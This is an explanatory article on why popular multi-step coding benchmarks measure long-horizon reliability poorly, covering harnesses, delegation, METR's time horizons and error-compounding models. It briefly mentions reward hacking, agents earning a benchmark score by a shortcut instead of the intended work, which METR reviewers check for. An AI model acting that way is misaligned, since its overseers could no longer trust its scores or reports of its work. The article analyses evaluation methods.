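# Why some multi-step coding benchmarks are weak evidence of long-horizon reliability

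## What makes a coding task long, and what are a harness and a subagent?

A coding benchmark is a fixed set of programming tasks with automatic scoring. Typically, an AI system gets a copy of a software project and an instruction, works on the project, and is then scored by tests it cannot see. Systems search files, run commands and edit code dozens of times before they finish, so a high score can look like evidence of long-horizon reliability, which is the probability that a system finishes long tasks correctly, run after run, without human intervention. How strongly the score supports that conclusion depends on what makes a task long and what the system consists of.

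### From model to agent

A language model takes in text and produces text, but it cannot open a file or run a program on its own. Developers therefore put it inside a harness (many papers call it a scaffold), which is software that gives the model tools, manages the text it receives, runs checks and controls when it continues or stops. An agent is a model and a harness working together on a task. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex are coding harnesses, though people often use those names for the whole agent.

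Suppose a user asks why an online shop charges the wrong tax on some orders. The harness sends the model one long text containing standing instructions, a list of available tools and the user's question. The model replies with a tool call, perhaps to search the project for the word "tax". The harness runs the search, appends the result to the text and sends everything back. The model then replies with a call to open one of the files found, the harness opens it, and the process repeats. The loop ends when the model replies with an answer instead of a tool call, or when the harness reaches a limit on time or on tokens, the word fragments that models process. Everything between the user's question and the final answer is one interaction turn, regardless of the number of tool calls.

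The text grows with every pass, but the model can process only a limited amount at once, called its context window. The model keeps nothing between passes, so even the simplest harness provides some of the agent's memory. The agent can use a discovery from the fifth tool call at the fiftieth only if the harness has kept it in the text or the agent finds it again, for instance in a notes file it wrote earlier.

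Many harnesses do more than run a model with tools on a single task. Gorinova, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2026) distinguish two layers in *Position*, a paper on the shortcomings of coding benchmarks. An inner "agent harness" runs a model with tools on a single task. An outer "system harness" turns larger goals into tasks, hands each task to one or more inner harnesses, and routes the output through tests and reviews. They say coding benchmarks operate at the inner layer, while agentic coding at scale happens at the outer one. The word "harness" covers both, but it matters which layers a score includes, because the outer layer may be doing the planning.

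### How a lead agent starts a subagent

A harness can offer a tool that starts another agent. The agent that uses this tool is the lead agent, and the one it starts is a subagent. Handing all or part of a task to a subagent is called delegation.

A subagent runs the same kind of loop as the lead agent, inside one of the lead agent's tool calls. The lead agent writes a task description, such as "find where the shop sets the tax rate for Norway and report the file and line". The harness opens a fresh context that contains the description, typically without the lead agent's history. The subagent makes perhaps thirty tool calls to search and read files, and its final message goes back to the lead agent as the result of a single tool call. The thirty intermediate results never enter the lead agent's context.

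Whole software projects can run like this. Gorinova and colleagues built NS2, an open-source system in which a product-manager agent breaks a requested feature into smaller GitHub issues. Software-engineering agents implement those issues in isolated sessions, and other agents review the code, check the quality of the tests and decide whether the work moves forward or goes back for revision.

Delegation works best for a job that someone can describe in full before it starts, such as finding the Norwegian tax rate. It is much harder to delegate the repair of a design that the lead agent has been reworking for three hours, because the right instruction depends on many details from those hours, and the lead agent has to include them in the description. Splitting the work into separate sessions doesn't remove this kind of dependency either. If the second issue builds on the code from the first,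 the new session has to recover what it needs from the project's files or the record in the issue tracker, which now hold part of what a single agent would have had to keep in context.

### Four measures that all go by the name of length

People call a coding task long when the agent makes many tool calls, when it uses many tokens or much clock time, when the task would take a human expert many hours, or when the task requires many steps that build on one another. A task can easily be long by one of these measures and short by another.

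The number of tool calls is the easiest measure of task length to count and probably the least informative. An agent can read the same file in one call or ten, and one shell command can do the work of five separate calls. Delegation also makes the count ambiguous, since handing work to a subagent that makes thirty calls counts as one call or thirty-one, depending on whether the subagent's own calls are included.

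Tokens and clock time have a similar weakness, because they describe the run more than the task. METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, does not report how long agents take on its tasks, because the time varies so much with the setup and the company serving the model. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the page where METR keeps its measurements, adds that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, largely because they take fewer actions. Agents can often write code in one go that a person would write piece by piece.

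Human expert time is closer to a property of the task itself, because it doesn't depend on how directly the agent reaches the answer. But a task can take an expert a day because it is tedious, because it requires one rare insight, or because each hour's work depends on the hour before, and the number of hours doesn't show which.

A dependent step is one that an agent can do correctly only by using the results of earlier steps. We can draw each step of a task as a dot, with an arrow from one dot to another wherever the second step needs the first. The length of the task, in this sense, is the longest path along the arrows. Adding steps alongside this path makes the task bigger but not longer. A long-horizon task is one with a long chain of dependent steps that nobody can split into short independent jobs.

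A log of tool calls can show two runs as equally long, at forty actions each, even though one makes a single change to the code and the other makes forty. In the first run, the agent hunts for a bug. It searches, reads, and runs the program with different inputs, then changes one line at the fortieth action. In the second, the agent builds something in forty successive changes. It designs a data format, writes code that stores records in that format, adds a feature that reads the records, and then meets a new requirement that the format doesn't suit.

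One could object that the bug hunt is a chain as well, since each search follows from what the last one turned up. That's true of how the agent got there. It is less true of what the task requires. Someone who guesses the right line on the first try can write the correct fix at once, and nothing from the thirty-nine earlier actions survives in the finished code. A wrong turn in the search costs some time and then it is over. In the second run there is no such way round, because change thirty edits functions that exist only because of the changes before it, and a poor decision at change three is still sitting in the code at change forty. (Some debugging really does belong with the second run, namely when each repair exposes a new fault that makes sense only in light of the earlier repairs.)

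### METR's time horizon

The best-known way to measure a task's length is by how long it takes humans. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) proposed the 50% time horizon, which is the time humans typically take on tasks that an AI completes with a 50% success rate.

To measure how long its tasks take people, METR pays skilled professionals, with about five years of relevant experience on average, to attempt most of them, and takes the geometric mean of the times of successful attempts. For the rest, it uses expert estimates or times from quality checks. The tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Each agent then attempts every task in six independent runs. METR chooses a harness for each model using a small practice set, so the result is strictly a property of the agent, meaning the model and harness together.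 Reviewers check suspicious runs for reward hacking, which means earning the score by a shortcut instead of doing the intended work.

For each agent METR then fits a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that falls from near-certain success on short tasks to near-certain failure on long ones. In terms of human time $t$ it has the form

$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}}$$

where $\beta$ sets how steeply success falls and $h$ is the 50% horizon, since the formula gives one half when $t = h$. METR (2026) gives the same relation turned round, so that one can read off the horizon for any success rate $p$:

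$$t_p = h\left(\frac{1}{p} - 1\right)^{1/\beta}$$

If an agent has a 50% horizon of four hours and $\beta$ is 1, its 80% horizon is one hour. If $\beta$ is 0.5, success falls more gradually as tasks get longer, and the 80% horizon is fifteen minutes. Agents with the same 50% horizon can therefore have quite different levels of reliability. Both horizons come from one curve with two parameters, so the 80% figure is not a separate measurement. METR points out, in a note on the method's limits, that an agent's 80% horizon can therefore fall when the agent improves on the hardest tasks.

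The 99% horizon would be useful for judging reliability, but the data don't support the value the formula gives (about two and a half minutes for the agent with $\beta$ of 1). METR estimates in the same note that actually measuring it would take around 300 highly diverse tasks in each band of task length, with far fewer than 1% of them broken or mislabelled.

An agent's success rate can also vary widely among tasks about as long as its 50% horizon. METR gives the example of an agent built on GPT-5, whose horizon was about two hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded every time on roughly a third, failed every time on another third, and was inconsistent on the rest.

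The horizon measures the difficulty of a task by how long it takes a human. METR describes it as the amount of "serial human labor" that the agent can replace at a 50% success rate. The most common misreading is that a horizon of eight hours means an agent can run alone for eight hours. The agent may need only a fraction of that time to complete the task.

METR counts only serial work when it measures how long a task is. It treats solving 1,000 separate one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times, not a 1,000-hour task, because 1,000 people could each take one problem and finish within the hour. It treats searching ten million words for specific pieces of information the same way. Its example of a proper multi-hour task is debugging in which each fix reveals new problems that make sense only to someone who knows what has already been tried.

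This rule brings human time much closer to the length of the chain by excluding tasks that anyone can trivially split into pieces. The two still differ because the rule doesn't count the steps in the remaining tasks, so an eight-hour task whose difficulty lies in one obscure discovery would pass. Evidence also suggests that human time translates unevenly into difficulty for AI. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without METR's assumption that difficulty rises linearly with the logarithm of human time. Difficulty for AI barely rose between tasks that take humans two minutes and tasks that take them thirty. Going from a three-minute horizon to a thirty-minute one is therefore much easier than going from thirty minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

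The human times are also uncertain. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that accounting for failed human attempts raises the horizons by 28 to 47 percent but changes their doubling rate by less than 10 percent. The trend is therefore more reliable than any single agent's horizon.

The older task suite could not measure the strongest agents precisely, because placing the 50% point on the curve requires tasks that the agent fails, and these agents failed few. METR estimated the 50% point for Claude Opus 4.5 at 4 hours and 49 minutes, with a 95% interval from under two hours to more than twenty. On 8 May 2026, METR added a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the suite it was then using.

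*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) introduced a newer suite on 20 November 2026. The suite adds more open-ended tasks and tasks with far longer estimated human times, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that most human times in the new suite are estimates. The May warning therefore applies to the older suite. The week-long figure shows that agents can do far harder work than they could a year ago, but it is still not based on a count of dependent steps.

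### Pseudo multi-step benchmarks

A pseudo multi-step benchmark is one whose runs contain many actions, but whose tasks an agent can pass by completing one or a few short, self-contained jobs. The phrase is descriptive and not an established term in the field.

A practical way to check whether a task is long is to write it down as a job description and give it to a fresh agent that has the project's files but no history. If the work it returns passes the hidden tests without correction, and the job contains no long chain of dependent changes, the task is short in the sense that matters here, even if the agent made eighty tool calls. A task that takes two or three such jobs in a row is not much longer. A task is long if the later job descriptions depend on many details from the earlier work, or if a single job consists of many changes that each build on the last.

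METR also calls its own tasks "self-contained", meaning that a newcomer can do them from the instructions, without years of familiarity with the project. A task can be self-contained in this sense and still contain a long chain of steps. A benchmark is pseudo multi-step when its tasks are both self-contained and short.

The label also doesn't mean that a task is easy. A one-line bug can take an expert a day to find, and an agent that finds it has shown skill at searching and reasoning about code, but not that it can handle the consequences of forty of its own earlier decisions. The label describes a task together with its scoring. A task designed to have ten stages that build on each other has only one if a short script satisfies the hidden tests.

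## How many dependent steps do the best-known coding benchmarks require?

SWE-bench Verified, SWE-bench Pro, Terminal-Bench and DeepSWE are four of the best-known coding benchmarks. Most SWE-bench Verified tasks require one or two dependent steps. SWE-bench Pro and DeepSWE tasks probably require more, though fewer than the size of their solutions suggests. Terminal-Bench tasks vary too much for a single figure. Counting dependent steps requires examining the tasks themselves, because the benchmarks' makers and analysts instead publish the size of the solutions, the time a person would need, or the number of actions that agents took.

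### Four checks

Four questions turn the idea of a long task into something a reader can check.

1. How long is the longest chain of actions that must happen in order? Only dependent steps count, so thirty searches that lead to one edit add almost nothing.
2. Can someone split the task into parts that need nothing from each other? Twelve unrelated corrections make a big task with a chain of one.
3. Could a fresh agent, given only the files and the request, carry on without loss? Suppose someone stops the run halfway and swaps the agent. If the newcomer only has to repeat some searching, the work depended little on memory. If it undoes a good decision because the reason for it is nowhere in the files, the work depended on memory a great deal.
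4. Can an early mistake that passes unnoticed spoil later work? A program that won't compile produces an error message, and the agent can repair it at once. A wrong assumption about how to round prices produces no error, and every later function that uses those prices inherits it.

Counting the dependent steps in a task involves some judgement, because most tasks have several correct solutions. The relevant count is the number of dependent steps in the easiest solution that would pass the tests.

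The number of user messages isn't one of the checks, because one message can ask for an entire compiler and twenty messages can be unrelated questions. All four benchmarks give the agent its whole request at once. *Coding-Agent Benchmarks Should Match Their Users' Task Flows* (2026) contrasts this with 4,782 sessions in which software engineers worked with agents in JetBrains programming tools. New features and bug fixes account for 93.8% of SWE-bench Pro's tasks but well under half of the engineers' messages. The engineers also asked for explanations, plans and reviews. This difference is a good reason to doubt that SWE-bench Pro represents everyday use, but it doesn't mean that the benchmark's tasks are short.

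### SWE-bench Verified

*What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?* (Brand and Denain, 2025), a report for the research group Epoch AI, describes a benchmark of 500 past fixes to twelve popular Python projects. The agent receives the text of the issue that reported the problem and the project as it stood before the fix. It returns a patch, a list of lines to add and remove. Two groups of hidden tests then decide the score. One group failed before the original fix and should now pass, and the other passed before and should still pass.

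Engineers who reviewed the dataset estimated how long each fix would take an experienced engineer who knew the project. They put 39% of the fixes under 15 minutes, 52% between 15 minutes and an hour, and only three of the 500 above four hours. Brand and Denain report that the original fixes changed an average of five lines in the quickest group and 14 in the next. Raykar reports in *What are popular AI coding benchmarks actually measuring?* that the median across the benchmark is four lines.

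The time estimates may be too low. METR had engineers fix four of the issues in the quickest group, and the fixes took 8, 26, 67 and 84 minutes. Four issues are too few to be strong evidence, and nobody recorded how well these engineers knew the projects. But extra time spent searching doesn't lengthen the chain of dependent changes.

A typical example comes from Django, the web framework that supplies nearly half of the tasks. The login code queried the database even when there was no username to look up. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reproduces the original fix, which adds two lines that stop early if the username or password is missing. The fix is a single change, so it has no chain of dependent steps. A fresh agent that took over halfway would only have to find the function again. A wrong edit would fail the tests, but there is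 no later work for it to spoil. Some of the larger tasks may well contain such chains. The fixes in the one-to-four-hour group, about 8% of the benchmark, average 50 changed lines.

The benchmark still measures whether an agent can use a user's report to find and fix a problem in a large codebase without breaking anything else. Brand and Denain regard near-perfect scores as strong evidence that models can fix small and medium issues in Python projects on their own.

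### Agentless and what came after

In 2024, Agentless, a system built by Xia, Deng, Dunn and Zhang, provided some of the best evidence about how these tasks are structured. It uses a fixed program instead of letting the model choose its next action. The program has the model locate the faulty code and write several candidate patches, then uses tests to help pick one. Brand and Denain list GPT-4o at 33.2% on SWE-bench Verified with Agentless, against 23% with SWE-agent, a harness that lets the model choose its next action.

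Agentless follows a sequence of steps fixed in advance: it finds the fault, edits the code, and checks the result. The tasks it solved must therefore have fitted that sequence. A task whose tenth step depends on an unforeseen result at the ninth would not fit. But this reasoning applies only to the tasks Agentless solved with GPT-4o, which made up a third of the benchmark. Its lead over agents that chose their own actions was also partly due to the models of the time, which were worse at making those choices than later models.

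Autonomous loops have since become the norm, and they can be very simple. SWE-agent's developers report scores of up to 74% on SWE-bench with mini-SWE-agent, a harness of about 100 lines of Python. The SWE-bench site's default ranking for Verified now uses this harness for every model. Models can now work out for themselves the sequence of steps that Agentless had to impose, but the tasks are no longer than before.

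OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores in February 2026, partly because of faulty tests. Its engineers audited 138 tasks that OpenAI's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. They found serious flaws in the tests or descriptions of 59.4% of these tasks, which is about 82 tasks, or 16% of the whole benchmark. Some tests required a function name that was not in the issue, and others checked behaviour that the issue did not describe.

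The second reason was contamination, meaning that models had seen tasks or solutions in training. Every frontier model OpenAI tested could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the issue for some tasks. GPT-5.2 wrote the two-line Django fix above from memory when given the task's ID and a snippet of the description. A model that remembers the fix doesn't have to search for it, and the search is most of the work in a task like that one.

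Neither reason concerns task length. A benchmark with sound tests and unseen issues would avoid both problems but could still consist entirely of five-line fixes.

### SWE-bench Pro

OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement. Deng, Da and colleagues (2025), in *SWE-Bench Pro*, wanted larger and less contaminated tasks. They collected 1,865 tasks from 41 projects and left out trivial edits. The original solutions average 107.4 lines across 4.1 files. Datacurve, the maker of DeepSWE, describes the tasks as single-file changes, which conflicts with Deng and colleagues' figure. Deng and colleagues call the tasks long-horizon and say they may take a professional hours to days.

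As in SWE-bench Verified, the agent returns a patch, which is scored by running hidden tests. But the agent gets much more information than in Verified, because the project and problem statement come with a list of requirements written by people who could see the tests. Where the tests expect particular functions or classes, the agent also gets their names and locations.

Raykar reproduces one task in full. The agent must fix a web application's admin panel, which shows the wrong status for users who haven't confirmed their email address. Twelve requirements follow the description. Each of three database adapters needs a new function, `db.mget`, that fetches many records at once. A helper must use `db.mget` to look up confirmation records, and the code that loads user details must use the helper to mark each address as pending or expired.

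An agent could write the helper correctly before any of the adapters exist, even though the work looks like a chain of three with the adapters at the bottom and the user details at the top. The requirements state what `db.mget` takes, what it returns, in which order, and what it does about missing records. The three adapters don't depend on each other either, and several other requirements concern separate functions. The request already includes the design decisions that would have made later steps depend on earlier ones if the agent had to make them. A fresh agent could also take over quite easily, because most of what it needs is in the request.

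When Deng and colleagues removed the extra text (the requirements and interface), GPT-5's score fell from 25.9% to 8.4% and Claude Opus 4.1's from 22.7% to 8.2%. They attribute the drop to tests that accept only a narrow range of solutions, so an agent that has to guess names can fail with working code. Agents may also handle the work less well when they have to design it themselves, and the experiment can't separate the two explanations.

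There is better evidence that SWE-bench Pro demands more than its predecessor. Deng and colleagues also tried Agentless, but set it aside after finding that it struggled to edit several files, so its fixed sequence of finding, editing and checking works less well than it did on the earlier benchmark. Success rates also fell sharply as the number of files in the original solution rose. An agent that scores well can carry out a detailed specification across several files of a large project. It is harder to say whether the difficulty comes from longer chains of dependent steps or just from more things to get right.

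### Why a bigger patch can still be a short task

In *Choosing Coding-Agent Benchmarks for Practice*, Shayanfar, Gallaba and Hassan (2026) studied what coding benchmarks demand. They analysed the original solutions to 2,487 tasks from five benchmarks: SWE-bench Verified, SWE-Gym Lite, FEA-Bench, FeatBench and FeatureBench. They then ran six agents on every task, for a total of 14,922 runs. Three agents used Claude models in Claude Code, and three used Qwen models in Qwen Code.

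They described each solution by three properties. Spread is how widely the change is distributed across files and directories. Novelty is the share of changed lines that are additions. Centrality covers how many other parts of the project are connected to the affected code, how often people have edited that code recently, and how complex it is. Every pair of benchmarks differed on at least two of these properties, including pairs with the same label, such as "feature implementation". For all six agents, successful runs tended to involve changes that were less spread out and affected code that was less central.

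It is tempting to read this as evidence that agents fail on longer tasks. But none of the three properties measures a chain. One of the indicators of spread, for example, is

$$H = \frac{1}{\ln n}\left(p_1 \ln\frac{1}{p_1} + \dots + p_n \ln\frac{1}{p_n}\right)$$

where $n$ is the number of files changed and $p_k$ is the share of the changed lines that are in file $k$. It equals 1 when the lines are evenly distributed, and Shayanfar and colleagues set it to 0 when there is only one file. Correcting the same misspelt word in ten files, one line in each, scores 1, although no correction depends on another. Forty successive changes to one file score 0, even if each builds on the last. The study shows that agents have more trouble with scattered changes to central code. It leaves open how much of that trouble comes from dependence between steps. The associations were also fairly modest, and the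 tests behind them made no adjustment for the mix of benchmarks.

FeatureBench tasks can require a large patch without requiring a long series of dependent steps. The benchmark deletes at least 100 lines of working code from a project and has the agent restore the missing behaviour, usually with the outlines of the functions still in place, so much of the design survives. The line count also overstates the work involved. Comments and documentation make up 33.8% of the lines in the original solutions, and when Claude Opus 4.6 passed, its patch was usually smaller than the original.

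### DeepSWE

The reference solutions for DeepSWE's 113 tasks are larger still, averaging 668 lines according to Datacurve, about six times the figure for SWE-bench Pro. People wrote the tasks from scratch for 91 open-source projects and never submitted the solutions to those projects, as Epoch AI notes, so a model is less likely to have seen an answer in training.

The agent receives a project and a description. The descriptions have a median length of 273 words, according to *The DeepSWE Scenario Catalog*. The agent works without internet access and commits its changes when it finishes. Datacurve's *DeepSWE* page explains that the grading software then extracts those changes as a patch, applies them to a clean copy and runs hidden tests. The tests check what the program does, regardless of its internal names or structure.

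That last rule probably matters more than the line count. SWE-bench Pro tasks often specify the names and behaviour of functions in advance. On DeepSWE, the agent has more freedom to choose them, and its later code has to fit those choices.

*Agentic Tests Beyond the Bug Hunt* quotes a task that involves extending a small programming language called ABS. The language already lets a programmer take part of a list by giving a start and an end. The agent has to add a third number, the step, so that a programmer can, for instance, take every second item. In a typical language implementation, the agent would first change the parser, which reads the program text, to recognise the third number. It would then need a place to store the number in the parser's output before it could change the code that carries out the operation. It could test how steps interact with the existing rules for missing or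 negative positions only after making all these changes.

This task takes perhaps four dependent steps. Lists and strings both need the new feature, and the agent could handle them separately once the parser works. An agent starting fresh could work out most of the design from the code. Still, an early mistake can do real damage. If the parser stores a missing step value the same way as a step value of zero, the code built on it may treat two different programs as the same, and the agent might not notice until the hidden tests run.

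Datacurve calls DeepSWE's tasks long-horizon, and the label fits DeepSWE better than the other two benchmarks that grade patches. The label would be better supported by a measure of how much the steps in each task depend on one another, because a 600-line solution can be one long chain of dependent steps or six independent pieces of 100 lines. The catalog classes 45 of the tasks as intricate because they have many rules and special cases, but an agent can often handle special cases one at a time.

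The number of steps an agent takes also doesn't show how many the task requires. Datacurve's *DeepSWE v1.1* (2026) reports the average number of agent steps for eight models on the same tasks. Kimi K2.7 Code averaged 149 steps and passed 31% of the time, while Claude Fable 5 averaged 88 and passed 70%. GPT-5.4 averaged 70 and passed 52%. All of them used mini-SWE-agent, so the difference doesn't come from the harness. Claude Fable 5 passed more often than Kimi with about 60 fewer steps, so the tasks can't have required those extra steps.

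DeepSWE measures whether an agent can design and build a sizeable feature inside an existing project from a fairly short description. By September 2026, agents could usually do this. LLM Reference, a site that tracks benchmark results, lists GPT-6 Astra at 74.1%.

### Terminal-Bench

 

On Terminal-Bench, the agent's answer is the state in which it leaves a computer, not a patch. *On Data Engineering for Scaling LLM Terminal Capabilities* (2026) lists four parts of a task: a written instruction, a container (an isolated software environment that acts as a separate computer), a set of tests and a reference solution. The agent receives the instruction and types commands in the container. According to Snorkel AI, the tests in version 2.0 check only the final state, not the commands that led to it. The agent has one attempt and passes only if every test succeeds, according to the UK AI Security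 Institute's *Terminal-Bench 2.0* page.

The 89 tasks in version 2.0 range from scientific computing to security and system administration, and the outcomes of the four checks vary by task. Epoch AI quotes a short task from an earlier version, in which the agent gets a file of measurements from a graphene sample, fits curves to two peaks in the data and writes the results to a file. The agent has to read the data before it can fit the curves, but the two fits don't depend on each other, and a single script could do the whole task.

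Other tasks involve compiling software, training models or configuring systems, where the order matters more. A server can't start before its software compiles, and nobody can test its settings before it starts. Many mistakes produce an error straight away, so they don't silently spoil later steps, but some go unnoticed, such as a wrong setting that affects only the results of a later training run. A fresh agent taking over would find the installed programs and saved files in the container, but it wouldn't know which approaches the first agent had tried without success.

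Epoch AI points out that the tasks require an agent to plan the necessary steps without being told what they are. This planning requirement and the benchmark's range are both strengths. The benchmark tests whether an agent can operate a computer to reach a stated result, which patch-writing benchmarks mostly don't test. Epoch AI reports a score for each combination of model and harness, because the harness can change the result.

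In June 2026 the Terminal-Bench (2026) team put both SWE-bench and Terminal-Bench tasks at minutes to hours, with solutions of up to 500 lines for SWE-bench and up to 10,000 for Terminal-Bench. The team created a separate format, Terminal-Bench Challenges, for work that takes days and produces at least 10,000 lines. Each benchmark in that format is a single large project.

The main benchmark has also become much harder. Terminal-Bench reports that Claude Fable 5 scored 83.8% on version 2.1 but 33.8% on version 3.0, which has 74 tasks, including longer-running ones. Longer chains may explain part of that drop, but the new tasks also cover formal proofs, chip designs and engineering drawings, so a model may fail because it lacks the expertise. As on DeepSWE, the number of actions is a poor guide to how many dependent steps the tasks require. GPT-5.6 Sol scored almost the same as Fable 5 with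 more actions and about half the tokens.

Faulty tasks caused some of the failures on Terminal-Bench. Terminal-Bench (2026) repaired 28 of the 89 tasks in version 2.0, some because outside software had changed and others because the instructions didn't match the tests. After the repairs, every task was solved by at least one agent. Version 4.0 fixed 19 more tasks and gave every task an eight-hour limit, which Terminal-Bench says frontier models rarely or never reach. The limit keeps slow runs from counting as failures, but it doesn't show that any task needs eight hours of connected work. To learn about long chains from Terminal-Bench, one would have to identify the tasks that contain them and score those separately.

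## What does success on short tasks imply about long ones?

Most tasks on the best-known benchmarks need only a few dependent steps, so using their scores to predict performance on longer tasks means extrapolating. The simplest way to extrapolate is to treat a long task as a chain of steps that must all succeed.

### The compounding formula

Suppose a model gets each step right with probability $p$, regardless of what happened at the other steps, and one wrong step ruins the task. The chance of completing $n$ steps is then $p^n$. Setting this to one half gives the 50% length, the number of steps at which success becomes a coin flip:

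$$n_{50} = \frac{\ln 0.5}{\ln p}$$

If each step succeeds independently with probability $p$, a model has a 50% chance of completing a chain of about 7 steps at $p = 0.9$, 69 at $p = 0.99$ and 693 at $p = 0.999$. Cutting the error rate by a factor of ten makes the chain about ten times longer. Raising per-step success from 99% to 99.9% would therefore barely change the score on a short benchmark, but it would let a model complete much longer tasks.

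Small differences in short-task scores also grow with task length. If an agent passes 90% of two-step tasks, the formula predicts that it will pass $0.9^{10}$, or 35%, of twenty-step tasks. For an agent that passes 95% of two-step tasks, it predicts 60%.

### The same model with a checker

A harness can check each step and have the model retry any that fail the check. Suppose the checker catches every error and never rejects correct work, the model gets two retries per step, and every attempt has the same 0.9 chance of being right. A step then fails only if all three attempts fail, so its success rate is $1 - 0.1^3 = 0.999$.

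If the checker catches only 80% of errors, an attempt is right with probability 0.9, wrong but accepted with probability 0.02, and wrong and sent back with probability 0.08. Over three attempts, the success rate is

$$0.9\,(1 + 0.08 + 0.08^2) \approx 0.978$$

| Checker, with two retries | Success per step | 50% length |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.900 | 7 steps |
| Catches 80% of errors | 0.978 | 31 steps |
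| Catches 95% of errors | 0.994 | 108 steps |
| Catches every error | 0.999 | 693 steps |

The model is the same in every row. An agent that completes hundreds of steps may use a model that errs once in a thousand steps, or one that errs once in ten but is paired with an excellent checker. We can't tell which from the length of the chain alone.

Extra retries help little when the checker misses some errors. If it catches 80% of them, allowing unlimited retries raises the task length at which the success rate is 50% only from 31 steps to 32, because the errors it misses don't trigger a retry.

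Assuming that retries are independent is also optimistic. Suppose the model fails 5% of steps however many times it retries, perhaps because it has misread the request, and its other errors are random. Its first-attempt success rate is still 0.9, but even with a perfect checker, its 50% length is only about 13 steps.

### Does each step stay equally hard?

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) tests whether accuracy stays constant over a long run. Each model gets a dictionary that pairs five-letter words with whole numbers from −99 to 99. On each turn, it receives a word and must look up the word's number and add it to a running total. The test measures only execution, because the model is given both the knowledge (the dictionary) and the plan (the words).

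All but the two smallest models were nearly perfect on the first step. But by turn 15, even the best of them, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of having made no errors. Sinha and colleagues also scored each addition separately, counting it as correct if the model added correctly to its previous total, even if that total was wrong. This accuracy also fell during the run, so the models were getting worse at the step itself.

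To find out why, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the conversation so that a chosen share of the model's earlier answers was wrong, then measured accuracy at turn 100. The more errors the history contained, the more new errors the model made, an effect they call self-conditioning. Smaller models also lost accuracy when the history was entirely correct, apparently because of its length. Very large models such as Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V3 were almost perfect with a correct history, but still got worse when it contained errors.

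Reasoning models, which write out their thinking before they answer, did not show this effect. Qwen3 models with thinking switched on kept their accuracy at turn 100 even when every earlier answer was wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning may have trained these models to get the task right instead of continuing the pattern of earlier answers. Another possible reason is that the models' input no longer included their thinking from earlier turns. Asking models to recheck their totals gave mixed results, partly because they made mistakes while rechecking.

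In a separate test, models received all the words at once. GPT-5 could add up 2,176 numbers with 80% accuracy, and Claude Sonnet 4 could add up 432. If the steps were independent, GPT-5's result would mean roughly one error in 10,000 steps. Both models date from 2025. Adding numbers leaves out most of what makes coding hard, such as choosing what to do next. Sinha and colleagues describe improvement on their task as necessary but not sufficient for long real-world work.

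If one wrong step ruins the task, self-conditioning doesn't by itself make long chains fail more often than $p^n$ predicts, because later errors can't ruin the task again. For a given average error rate, more runs finish without an error when the errors are concentrated in fewer runs. With ten steps and a 10% error rate, independent errors leave 35% of runs clean, but 90% are clean if the same number of errors all fall in one run out of ten. A chain does worse than $p^n$ only if its steps get harder before any error occurs, as they did for the smaller models with correct histories. Self-conditioning matters more in work where the agent could still repair an error, because it makes the repair less likely to succeed.

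Steps can get harder for reasoning models too. In *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, Zhao (2026) had Qwen3-8B, with reasoning on, solve chains of small calculations in which each result feeds into the next. The 24-step version of each problem was the first half of the 48-step version. In one experiment, the model got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs when they were the whole task, but in 573 of 800 when 24 more steps followed. The success rate for all 48 steps was about 50 percentage points lower than squaring the first-half success rate would predict.

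Most of the loss on the shared steps came from the longer lists of numbers in the prompt, although these added only 144 tokens. There was a smaller loss even when the calculations didn't depend on each other, so dependence isn't the only reason long tasks are harder. When Zhao gave the model the correct value at step 24 and set the second half as a new task, its error rate returned to the short-task level. A good checkpoint can do the same if someone knows the correct value.

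### Does METR's data follow the formula?

In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, Ord (2025) applied the compounding idea to the data behind METR's time horizon, measuring task length in minutes of human time instead of steps. He proposed that an agent has a constant chance of failing in each minute that the task would take a human. Under this model, doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success. The 80% horizon would be about a third of the 50% horizon, and the 99% horizon about a seventieth.

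This curve fitted the data roughly as well as METR's own, with one parameter instead of two. Ord took the fit as indirect evidence that long tasks consist of many subtasks that must all succeed, and that agents are poor at recovering from mistakes. Humans seemed to follow a different curve. They succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half. A constant failure rate would therefore predict about 6% success at twelve hours, but they still succeeded more than 20% of the time. Humans may be better than agents at correcting their mistakes, although Ord noted that mixing people of different ability could produce the same pattern.

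There was already some sign that the curve didn't fit agents perfectly. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), the published version of METR's paper, put 80% horizons at a quarter to a sixth of the 50% horizons. In February 2026, Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, concluded that the constant rate was probably wrong. A reanalysis by another researcher had used a more flexible curve,

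$$P(\text{success}) = e^{-(t/s)^k}$$

where $t$ is human time, $s$ sets the scale, and $k$ determines how the failure rate changes. A $k$ of 1 gives Ord's original model, and a lower $k$ means that the failure rate falls as the task goes on. The estimates were around 0.6 for agents and 0.37 for humans.

With $k$ at 0.6, an agent succeeds on 35% of tasks twice as long as its 50% horizon, compared with 25% under a constant rate. But its 99% horizon is about 1/1,200 of its 50% horizon, compared with about 1/70 under a constant rate. The data aren't sufficient to determine which curve to use at such high success rates. Ord points out that this curve gives a 99% horizon one-twentieth as long as METR's type of curve does, and calls such horizons "deeply uncertain".

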